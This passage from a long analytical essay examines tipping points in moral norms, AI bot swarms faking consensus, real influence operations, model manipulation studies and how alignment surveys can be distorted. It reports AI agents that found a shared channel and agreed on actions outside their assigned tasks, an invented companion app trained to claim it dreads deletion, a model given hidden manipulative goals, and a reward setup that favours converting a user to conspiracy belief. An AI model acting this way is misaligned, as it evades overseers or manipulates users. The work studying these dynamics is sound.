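### Thirty residents and fifty machines

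Suppose 100 residents post about Sunday opening on a town forum, and 30 of them support it. Someone then adds 50 AI accounts that support it. Readers now see 80 supporters among 150 accounts, or 53%. If residents respond to that share according to the earlier curve, F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, about 55% of them will publicly support opening in the next round. That is past the curve's tipping point of 50%, so support keeps growing even if the forum then deletes every fake account.

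With only 30 AI accounts, readers see 46% support, and real support rises to 44%. If the forum deletes the accounts at that point, real support falls back. If it waits one more round, real support reaches 61% and no longer needs the fakes. How soon a platform acts can therefore matter as much as how many accounts it finds. (The example assumes that everyone sees all the accounts and trusts them equally, which makes the faker's job look easier than it is.)

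### What language models do among themselves

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* examines tipping in populations made up entirely of AI agents. Pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same letter, and groups of 24 settled on a shared letter even though their instructions didn't mention a group. Some populations favoured a particular letter even when agents choosing alone showed no preference, so testing each agent separately would have missed the bias. Committed minorities could overturn the shared letter, but they had to be larger if the population favoured that letter. Populations of one model abandoned the less favoured letter even without a committed minority.

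Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they learned in training about such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models assumed they had a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first match, the group would never have agreed, and no minority could then have changed its mind. The reply makes it unlikely that the models were following a memorised script. But if they learned from research on how people play, any resemblance to people is weaker evidence about human behaviour.

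Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, estimated the minority needed to replace each of eight words with each of the others in large populations. With one DeepSeek model, 3% was enough to replace a certain word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. Some changes were easier in two steps, through a third word, and a few were possible only that way. But fewer than 10% of the two-step routes needed a smaller minority, adding both steps together, than the direct change.

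None of these percentages can be read across to people's moral norms:

- Like the human players who named faces, the agents had no stake in the words and risked little by switching early.
- Each agent remembered only its last few rounds, and every agent in a population was a copy of the same model.
- The gap between 3% and 63% comes from how one model responds to two particular words, and other models gave different figures.

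Even for naming games, these results differ widely from the roughly 25% found with human players, and the 2025 experiment does not treat its agents as stand-ins for people. Still, a norm's stability may also depend on the alternative among people. Flint and colleagues mention a study of whether an intermediate practice could help shift the norm of female genital cutting in Somalia, with the risk that this practice would itself become entrenched.

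The findings are more relevant to AI agents that work together. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents that were meant to run in isolation found a shared channel, developed conventions within hours and agreed within days on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. A swarm might drift from its operator's aims in a similar way.

### Exposure to Russian accounts

Before language models could write convincing posts, Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to run accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American users to their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election campaign. It estimates that the accounts' posts could have reached 32 million Americans, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans had about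 nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's daily feed contained about 4 posts from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in people's views on issues, their perception of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For nearly all the measures of opinion, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit does not exclude a relationship as large as the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found for X's ranked feed, though most of the estimates were close to zero. The study was observational and covered only Twitter.

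Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, followed 1,239 Twitter users for a month in late 2017. Interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. But only 44 people in the main analysis first interacted with the accounts that month, so the study could have missed a modest effect. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper in which users tweeted differently after Russian accounts contacted them. This is only a correlation, but it concerns public expression, which could change even if private attitudes did not.

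Neither survey asked people what they thought *most Americans* believed, so neither tested whether the accounts had changed perceived norms. The surveys are better evidence about the accounts' reach. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the 2016 operation was slow and expensive because people ran it, and that AI removes this limit. But most users saw few of the posts, and those who saw the most were probably already sympathetic. Producing posts faster and at lower cost would not by itself solve either problem.

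### AI-run operations in 2025 and 2026

Much of what is known about recent operations comes from companies that detect them, as in three reports from OpenAI. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases of misuse, including covert influence attempts and comment spamming. *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and used ChatGPT to write posts and help automate their accounts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported banning two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish.

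The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six races in the American midterm elections of November 2026. About one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Fake accounts attacked candidates from both parties, and people rather than software ran some of them. Cyabra said real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, which suggests few people saw the fake posts there. It found no evidence that the posts changed any votes.

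Operators also fake signs of popularity. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes a video with 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Researchers attribute the campaign behind the video to a Russian operation that inflated view counts.

A different Russian operation got more attention. According to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), 15 suspected bots immediately shared two fake videos about a Senate candidate. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of them, and one of the videos had about 857,000 views within a day. OpenAI similarly concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the popularity of the accounts that posted probably drove engagement in some of its cases, and that AI-made content alone was not decisive.

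These cases confirm that people use AI to run fake accounts, but none clearly shows a self-directed swarm like the ones Schroeder and colleagues describe. In October, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that officials feared large AI-planned campaigns, though it wasn't clear that any were targeting the midterms. These reports would also miss the best-concealed operations. Most of the reports concern candidates or foreign policy, so they provide little evidence about moral norms.

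### Remedies and anonymous speech

Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences. Platforms would continuously look for statistically unusual coordination, and outsiders would audit the results. Users could choose to label or hide posts that probably came from a swarm. Platforms would stop paying for such content and count fake engagement for less when they rank posts. A network of universities, charities and international bodies would publish verified incidents. (The preprint had wanted the United Nations to back this network.)

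Platforms that look for coordination don't have to decide what is true, but real campaigns are coordinated too. Suppose that 10,000 accounts are discussing the Sunday rule and 200 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real residents will flag 180 fakes and 196 residents. Many of those residents may have only just dared to speak, because a real tipping point also produces a sudden burst of similar posts.

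Platforms could instead ask users to prove that they are human, but millions of people have no formal identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. If people had to use their real names, dissidents and whistleblowers could no longer speak safely. This requirement could also increase preference falsification, because an opponent of the Sunday rule who would criticize it anonymously might support it under her own name.

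Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify that they are human and still post anonymously, or charging a symbolic fee. Anonymous verification would preserve more free speech than a real-name rule, but users would have to trust that nobody could link the check to their posts. This verification also wouldn't stop people from letting a machine post from their verified accounts.

### When people know that agreement can be faked

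Suppose a burst of posts in favour of Sunday opening is 80% likely to appear on the forum if most residents support opening and 20% likely if they don't. A reader who started out thinking these two cases equally likely should, after seeing a burst, think there is an 80% chance that most residents support opening. But if she also started out thinking there was a 50% chance that someone would fake a burst whatever residents thought, then a burst was 90% likely if most residents support opening and 60% likely if they don't. She should then put the chance of majority support at only 60%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

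Her distrust protects her from faked agreement, but it also makes her discount a real burst of agreement by the same amount. It therefore tends to protect whichever norm is already in place, even one that most people privately dislike. Marta's colleagues would find it harder to learn online that they all want to go home. After a new norm has taken hold, its opponents can also dismiss the real majority that supports it as bots.

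Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to fall silent or move to private groups, and others to rely on celebrities and verified accounts. Some operators may want to be caught, because exposure spreads doubt. But people might also turn to reliable news organisations, or to signals that are harder to fake, such as secret ballots, careful surveys and crowds in the street. A march like those in Leipzig is good evidence that many people agree, though the marchers have to show their faces.

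These are predictions, and there is little evidence on how people respond when they learn that agreement was faked. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes experiments by Thorson in which misinformation kept influencing people's attitudes even when they recognised it as false. Faked agreement might have a similar effect, but the experiments did not test this.

People may also conform even when they privately distrust the posts. Suppose Dora is certain that the posts are fake but thinks her neighbours believe them. She will expect her neighbours to act as though the majority were real, and she may play along. A warning label that only she can see does not solve this. She needs to know that her neighbours have been warned too, which is more likely if someone exposes the fake accounts publicly.

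## When a rapid moral change counts as unreflective

People may call a moral change unreflective because it involved deception or because it happened quickly, and these are different complaints. If fifty fake accounts turned a town in favour of letting shops open on Sundays, most people would say that the town had never really thought about it. Some would say the same of any moral norm that changed within a year or two, even if nobody had faked anything.

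The fourth step of the claim about AI is that the change would be unreflective, meaning that people have not weighed the reasons for the new view and would not endorse it if they did. A teenager who opposes cruelty to animals because her friends do, but who would still oppose it after thinking hard, meets only the first condition, so her view does not count as unreflective.

### The argument from speed

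People who distrust sudden moral change often reason roughly like this:

1. The change was fast.
2. Few people can have weighed the reasons in so short a time, so most of them changed because others did.
3. What other people do or think is not a moral reason.
4. So most people who hold the new view hold it without justification.

This argument has weaknesses at every step. Even if it worked, the new view could still be correct, since people can be right by luck, and they might also endorse it on reflection.

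A public change can be fast even when the thinking behind it was slow. In the village with the Sunday rule, eight people had opposed the rule all along, and only their public reversal was quick. In *The Life of Honor*, a lecture based on his book *The Honor Code*, Appiah (2012) points out that critics had attacked both duelling and footbinding for centuries before either practice ended. A Chinese writer of the Song dynasty objected that footbinding caused small children "limitless pain". The arguments were therefore available, but the people who eventually changed may not have thought about them.

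The third premise is plausible if it means that popularity alone doesn't make something right. But what other people do can affect whether an act is harmful. Once enough Chinese families had pledged to accept brides with unbound feet, leaving a daughter's feet unbound no longer hurt her chances of marrying, so the pledges gave her mother a moral reason to stop binding them. Other people's views can also be evidence, at least if they didn't all copy one another. A manager who learns that thirty of his staff resent having to stay late has learned whom the rule burdens.

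Conformity had also upheld the old norm. Before the newsletter appeared, only three of the ten villagers (Ada, Ivan and Judith) said in public what they privately thought. Afterwards, everyone except Ivan did. If copying others discredits the new norm, it discredits the old one at least as much.

A defender of the old norm can reasonably argue that it survived generations of criticism, while the new one has not, if people were able to criticise the old norm openly. If they kept quiet for fear of their neighbours, the norm's age is poor evidence that anyone had tested it.

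### Revelation, coordination and manufacture

Abrupt changes differ in what people thought beforehand and in what made them change:

- In a *revelation*, people start to express views that they already held but had hidden.
- In *coordination*, people change together something that they already wished to change but could not safely change alone. They may never have hidden their wishes.
- In *manufacture*, an outside party produces the views themselves, or people's beliefs about what others think.

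Suppose that the number of people publicly opposing Sunday closing rises from one to three, four, eight and nine over five weeks in each of three villages. In the first village, most of these people had privately opposed the rule for years. In the second, the shopkeepers had openly wanted to open, but none could attract enough customers alone, so they signed an agreement to open together. In the third, a property developer filled the village forum with posts from invented neighbours. Because the counts are identical, an observer could not tell the villages apart by the speed of the change or the shape of the curve. The observer would need anonymous surveys from before the change and information about who had told the villagers what.

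A single change can also combine these kinds. The newsletter's false report of a second complaint exposed real opposition. If someone had planted the report, they would have both manufactured a perceived norm and set off a revelation. The villagers could reasonably object to the lie and still prefer to keep their shops open.

When people reveal views they had been hiding, what they say may reflect their considered views better than their earlier silence did. But the hidden views may not be considered ones, because people can hide prejudices they have never examined as easily as conclusions they have reached after years of thought.

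### Do moral revolutions depend on argument?

Appiah's account only partly supports the view that rapid moral change bypasses reflection. He attributes the end of duelling and footbinding to changed ideas of honour, since the moral arguments against both practices had long been familiar. In 1614 the English lawyer Francis Bacon predicted that gentlemen would give up duelling once barbers and butchers took it up. The politician Richard Cobden recalled in 1859 that duels had become disreputable among the upper classes as soon as drapers' assistants began fighting them. A gentleman who stopped duelling because it had become disreputable had not considered whether it was wrong to shoot someone over an insult. But he might well have endorsed the change if he had, so it was not unreflective in the full sense.

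The end of footbinding is a less clear case of moral change that bypassed reflection. In the 1890s the reformer Kang Youwei complained to the Chinese throne that the custom made the country a laughing stock. Appiah denies that Kang cared only about reputation. Kang agreed with the foreign critics that footbinding was pointlessly cruel, and their contempt made him see his country as they did. On this view, honour can push people to act on a reason they already accept. But as Appiah acknowledges, ideas of honour also lead some men to kill female relatives, so an appeal to honour does not guarantee good reasoning.

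A historian of slavery, reviewing *The Honor Code* for The New York Review of Books, objects that Appiah underrates moral argument. Slavery had met hardly any protest for millennia, and even the Quakers, later famous as abolitionists, resolved to give up slaveholding and slave trading only in 1758–1761. Large numbers of people in Britain, France and America first encountered antislavery arguments late in the eighteenth century, and the first antislavery societies followed. The objection is strong for slavery, because the arguments reached the public not long before the change, but weaker for duelling. The reviewer also concedes that nobody can determine the main abolitionists' actual motives.

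The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain when moral argument has any effect. They study inclusiveness, the extension of moral concern to more people and animals, which they consider mostly an improvement. On their account, humans evolved to exclude outsiders when they detect signs of threat, such as disease or competition for resources, and to include them when conditions are mild. Gibbard notes in his review of their book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, that people respond to how harsh they *believe* conditions are, so a demagogue can make them less inclusive by frightening them.

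If moral views only followed such cues, reflection would have little to do with either inclusion or exclusion. Buchanan and Powell therefore add "open-ended normativity", the ability to identify, examine and revise one's own norms. Gibbard finds this plausible but incomplete, because people who examine their norms can also make them worse, and because nobody has explained why some moral thoughts convince people and others don't.

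In *Précis*, a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) partly answers this by describing the conditions that reasoning needs. People can try to treat like cases alike and still endorse exclusion if they start with mistaken beliefs about which differences matter. He thinks such reasoning helped widen moral concern only once other conditions were in place, including mass literacy and a culture of giving reasons to one another.

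He also hopes that societies will one day deliberately create environments that favour inclusive moralities, and suggests that doing so might be the highest expression of human autonomy. That depends on who designs the environment. If a few experts designed it secretly, they would be manufacturing a moral change, even if their intentions were good.

Philip Kitcher's account addresses that worry because it requires the people affected to take part. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he denies that moral progress consists in discovering truths that exist independently of us. He thinks societies make progress when they change their practices to overcome problems, ideally through a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected. The bookseller Akademika's description of his book adds that participants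 should be well informed, ready to engage with one another's perspectives, and looking for actions they can all tolerate.

Kitcher thinks that the abolition of slavery and the expansion of opportunities for women took needlessly long, and that the acceptance of same-sex love was unusually quick. A slow change may only mean that people refused to listen. But hardly any norm, old or new, came out of the kind of conversation he describes, so his standard is more useful for comparing changes than for approving them. We can use it to ask whether the people affected had more say during the change than under the old norm.

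### When technology changes the question

People can also change their moral views because technology has changed their circumstances. Philosophers such as Tsjalling Swierstra call this *technomoral change*. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, by Steinert and others, examines four historical cases and finds that technology contributed to moral change in several ways. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra group technology's effects by whether they change how people make decisions, relate to one another or perceive a situation.

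Some of these effects give people new reasons. Reliable contraception made sex before marriage less risky, so someone who had objected to it because of the risk could sensibly reconsider.

Other effects are easier to miss. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts shape a technology's effects, and gives brain death as an example. Ventilators can keep a body's organs working after the brain has stopped. If such a patient counts as dead, a surgeon who removes the heart is not killing anyone. Someone who learned the term but not the debate behind it might accept that conclusion without realizing it was ever disputed.

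### Persuasion and manipulation

Not all outside influence is objectionable, since an outsider can also change people's views by offering good arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes two ways of changing someone's mind. In *rational persuasion*, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so the listener changes her mind only if these survive her scrutiny. In *manipulation*, the persuader bypasses or weakens her ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself, even if it fails or leaves the listener no worse off.

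Researchers tested a language model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. The model could change what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much they changed. The size of a change, like its speed, is therefore poor evidence of manipulation.

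The same true statement can inform people or exploit them, depending on how it is used. If Dora is wondering whether it is safe to speak out, "most of your neighbours want the shops open" is what she needs to know. If a campaigner offers it to someone who tends to follow the crowd as proof that opening the shops is right, he is exploiting that person's wish to conform.

Because a chatbot can talk to a million users, it could leave the public worse informed by giving them only arguments for one side, even if every argument were sound. If its developer had secretly told it to favour that side, it would also fail the requirement to be open about the goal.

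### Three tests

A way to judge a particular change is to ask whether people's new views would survive three things:

- **Learning the origin.** Would they keep the view if they found out how they had come to hold it?
- **Hearing the opposition.** Would they keep it after hearing the best case against it from someone who believed that case?
- **Time.** Would they still hold it a year later if nobody went on promoting it?

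Researchers could try this on people who had recently changed their minds. They might tell a random half how the change had spread, or present them with the opposing case, then question everyone anonymously immediately afterwards and again a year later. They should do the same with people who still hold the old view. If 70% of the converts kept the new view and only 55% of the holdouts kept the old one, the new view would be better supported by reflection, even if it had spread in a month.

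Each test can mislead. Everyone's moral views come partly from upbringing and luck, so learning where a view came from matters only if it removes a reason the person relied on. Someone who adopted a view because a thousand neighbours seemed to share it loses that reason if the neighbours turn out to be bots, but someone convinced by an argument that a bot posted still has the argument. A fanatic's view will survive any opposing case, so researchers should also check whether people can state that case fairly. A view may also last because it has become risky to abandon, so answers must be anonymous.

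### 1989, a false trend and the moral status of AI

The revolutions of 1989 count as fairly reflective. They partly revealed opinions people already held and partly resulted from recent changes of mind, as the communist governments' secret surveys suggest. An East German who had long disliked his government would have had no reason to like it better on learning that his neighbours marched because others were marching. He had heard the official case all his life, though he had probably had less chance to hear good criticism of the alternatives. Free elections later let people reconsider in secret. People who had been content and invented grievances afterwards are exceptions, since their new opinions may have been as much for show as their old ones.

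A false trend message does worse, but not always. The campaign that pushed a minority practice past its tipping point did so by claiming support that didn't exist. Someone who had long wanted to join, and was only waiting for others, would probably stay after learning of the lie, because by then others had joined. Someone who concluded that the practice must be right because so many people were coming round to it would lose her reason for thinking so. The later converts wouldn't restore it, since they had followed people who were themselves misled. How long the change lasts is a poor test of whether it was reflective, because participation above the tipping point sustains itself whether or not anyone would endorse it.

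The third case is a shift in views about the *moral status* of AI, meaning whether an AI system's interests matter for its own sake. Suppose a popular companion app tells users that it dreads being deleted, and more and more people come to believe that it has feelings. Within two years, most users think deleting the app is wrong. Then they learn that the company trained it to say these things because doing so kept people subscribed. The app's words would no longer be good evidence that it has feelings, so anyone who had relied on them should reconsider. But the words wouldn't be evidence that it lacks feelings either, and a user persuaded by an independent argument about consciousness could keep her view.

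In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical purposes, not as a fact to discover. Courts can arrest a ship, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Leibo and colleagues also warn that designers can exploit the social instincts that lead people to treat software as a person. On their view, the users' mistake would be about what the app was for and whom the new norm benefited. A critic could reply that if an AI system can suffer, a community that denies it any status is also mistaken about the system, however useful the denial is.

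Kitcher's method gives a voice to everyone affected, which is hard to apply here because it is disputed whether an AI system is among them. Either counting its statements as testimony or ignoring them would assume an answer about whether it has interests. People therefore have to hear arguments on both sides from others who don't sell the product. A company could also train its systems to deny having feelings, and people persuaded by those denials would have no better grounds for their view than the users of the companion app.

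## Measuring public values for AI while opinion is moving

If a company trains its companion app to deny having feelings and then surveys the app's users about whether AI systems deserve moral concern, the answers will partly reflect how the company trained the app. This is one problem with the fifth step of the claim about AI, in which developers base their alignment targets on the public's changed views. How serious the problem is depends on what developers ask people and how they use the answers.

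### How developers consult the public

The most common method is the *preference rating*, in which a paid rater picks the better of two answers to the same request. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ratings used to train one Anthropic model came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census.

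In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for how a chatbot should behave and to vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 proposals remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

To choose among the proposals, the researchers sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, then scored each proposal by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is 0.57. A cut-off of 0.723 produced a list with as many ideas as Anthropic's existing one. About half the ideas overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. A research model trained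 on the public's list did about as well at language and maths as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less social bias.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process involves a kind of majority rule. But a proposal needs roughly 85% agreement in both groups to pass, well above a majority. If the groups had matched the American parties in 2022, a rule telling chatbots to treat same-sex marriage as acceptable would have scored 0.87 × 0.55, or 0.48, and failed. The opposite rule would have scored even lower. The method therefore leaves out most moral norms that are in the middle of changing.

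For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers instead of rules. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests where the best response was a matter of judgement. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in.

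Developers can also use existing opinion surveys. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in two international surveys and the answers people gave in each country. They used it to measure a model, not to train one. By default, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes OpinionQA, which compares models with 60 American demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues don't claim that a model should match any country's average, and they note that opinions "continuously evolve", which a fixed dataset can't capture.

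### A jump in the polls without a change of mind

Suppose that 60% of a country privately supports assisted dying, but a third of these supporters hide their view. An open poll finds 40% support. Then a popular politician talks on television about her father's last months, the hidden supporters start to say what they think, and the next poll finds 60%. Support appears to have risen by 20 points, although nobody has changed their mind. An AI developer who followed the polls would have mistaken the minority view for the majority view before the broadcast, and would have wrongly concluded afterwards that the public's values had changed.

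More generally, if s is private support, h is the share of supporters who hide it and k is the share of opponents who falsely claim to support it, an open poll finds

s(1 − h) + (1 − s)k

If the broadcast also makes a quarter of opponents pretend to agree, measured support is 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 70%. Measured support can also move in the opposite direction from private support. If private support had dropped from 60% to 50% just as supporters stopped hiding their views, measured support would still have risen from 40% to 50%.

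Training could magnify the error. Developers often convert preference ratings into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. If raters behave like the people in the open poll, an answer endorsing assisted dying would go from 0.41 points behind the competing answer to 0.41 points ahead. A system trained to give the higher-scoring answer could then go from always giving the competing answer to always endorsing assisted dying.

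Concealment probably did little harm to the projects described above. Few people have a reason to hide their view on whether a chatbot should be honest or easy to understand, and even on same-sex marriage, the list experiments found no clear concealment. Concealment matters more if developers ask about moral controversies in places where it is risky to give one of the answers.

### Surveys that are out of date on release

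A model reaches the public months after the surveys that shaped it, and people may use it for years. A developer who had surveyed people about Black Lives Matter in June 2020 and released a model that September would have been off by 12 points. Support for same-sex marriage never grew much faster than 2.5 points a year in the General Social Survey, so a year's delay would have caused a smaller error than the three-point sampling margin of a poll of 1,000 people. This delay is mainly a problem when opinion changes abruptly.

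A single survey also can't show whether 50% support is rising, falling or stable. Repeating the survey helps only if each round gets enough responses. If the votes in Huang and colleagues' project were spread evenly across the 275 proposals, each proposal received about 140. The margin of error for an evenly divided proposal would then be about eight points, and the margin for a change between two such surveys would be nearly twelve.

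### Survey answers that no person gave

Some survey answers may not come from people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI program that answers online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. It could also follow an instruction to push a poll's result in a chosen direction.

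Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a survey platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of its authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is reasonable.

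Later measurements suggest that AI agents answer surveys much more often on some platforms than on others. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person, and selected five that AI agents often failed but people rarely did. Of the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

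Respondents who failed the tests also rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than the others did (2.47 on average, compared with 1.04). Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI answers can shift a survey's results, but the difference could also arise because people who cheat with AI approve of doing so. The tests may also miss people who only get help with their wording. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question.

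When opinion is moving, machine answers may pull a poll towards the past. Suppose that support among people has just risen from 50% to 70%, but AI respondents still answer as people did before. If they make up 10% of the sample, the poll finds 68%, and if they make up 40%, it finds 62%. (A hostile operator could instead set them all to give the same answer, which would distort the result far more.)

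Researchers sometimes simulate respondents because it is cheaper than recruiting people. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* uses simulated answers only to help decide which questions to ask real people, though it cites a study in which a model reproduced participants' answers about as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* warns that simulated answers can vary less than real ones and can't replace human samples.

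Simulated respondents can also be caricatures. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", an answer only about 31% of Russians had given. Simulated respondents are especially unsuitable for detecting an abrupt change, because a model trained before the change has no record of it.

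### Fitting a system to opinions it influences

Even a perfect survey would not solve the problem of the companion app, whose maker influences the opinions it measures. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose preferences depend partly on what an AI system does. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system is scored by what Bob wants at each moment, it loses 100 points by showing him one, but this turns him into a believer, and it gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. After three rounds it is 100 points ahead, so its best strategy is to convert him.

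Serving Bob's original preferences prevents this, but it causes a problem if he already believed conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences. The system would then keep showing him those theories, and would steer him back towards them if he began to doubt them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if he still believes them he will ask for more.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can either reward influence that people may not want or make the system too cautious to be useful. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. They suggest that the model could extend to the changing preferences of a whole society. Four of the objectives have rough counterparts in how a developer might follow public opinion:

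| Preferences the system serves | Rough counterpart for public opinion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those people had at the start | One survey, never repeated | Entrenches old opinion, including its mistakes |
| Those people have at each moment | Constant updating | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Those people would have had without the system | Following a sample with little exposure to AI | Gives up improvements that the system could have helped people reach |
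| Every set of preferences people might have, acting only if none would prefer inaction | Rules acceptable both before and after a change | May permit almost nothing |

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model many users at once. Each user repeatedly receives private evidence about an unknown quantity and also consults an AI system, which learns from the users' beliefs. They mistake the AI for an independent source, so when it repeats their own beliefs back to them, they count the same evidence twice. If there are N − 1 users, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂ (where 1 means as much trust as in one's own), the group is certain to miss the truth when

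(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With a billion users, hardly any trust may be enough, depending on how the system counts them. If it treats all its users together as a single source, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Like the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, this one assumes that a true answer exists, which is open to dispute for moral questions.

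In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of a small language model opinions on four subjects from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's views. On every subject, they ended up near one extreme. However, the copies were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside the group.

Data from real users are less clear. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 people and measured the variety of their messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results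 were statistically significant.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary, say they don't know why the drops occurred, and recommend randomised trials. The variety of subjects people raise is also only a loose guide to the variety of their opinions, since two users can ask about abortion and disagree completely about it.

### Remedies and their costs

Anonymous questions are the simplest way to guard against respondents concealing their views. List experiments guard against this better but give less precise estimates. Neither method helps if a machine wrote the answers.

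Developers can also ask people both what they think and what they believe most others think, since the two can differ as widely as they did on same-sex marriage in 2012. If people's estimates of others' support rose between surveys but their own support did not, a developer would know that only the perceived norm had changed and could keep the alignment target unchanged. This requires people to report their own views honestly, so it works best in anonymous surveys.

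A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it shows who changed their mind and when. But some members drop out, and those who stay may think about the subject more than other people because they expect questions about it. The organisers must also verify each member's identity, or a bot that joins at the start could remain for years.

In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated groups and answers the questions again. The second set of answers should be closer to what the public would think after weighing reasons. But whoever writes the briefing can tilt it, and discussion can bring back the social pressure that anonymity had removed. Deliberating also makes participants less typical of the AI system's future users, most of whom won't have deliberated.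 OpenAI acknowledges that its method gave people too little time to deliberate and doesn't capture how principles shift over time.

To detect AI's own influence, developers could also track the opinions of people who rarely use it. If opinion changed only among users, AI might be the cause, but people who avoid chatbots probably differ from users in other ways, and they still talk to neighbours who use them. Huang and colleagues did nearly the opposite, screening out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier pilot without the filter had produced poor data. A randomised trial would be more informative. For example, a company could give some users, chosen at random, a version of its chatbot that stays neutral on a moral question, then compare their views with other users' views a year later.

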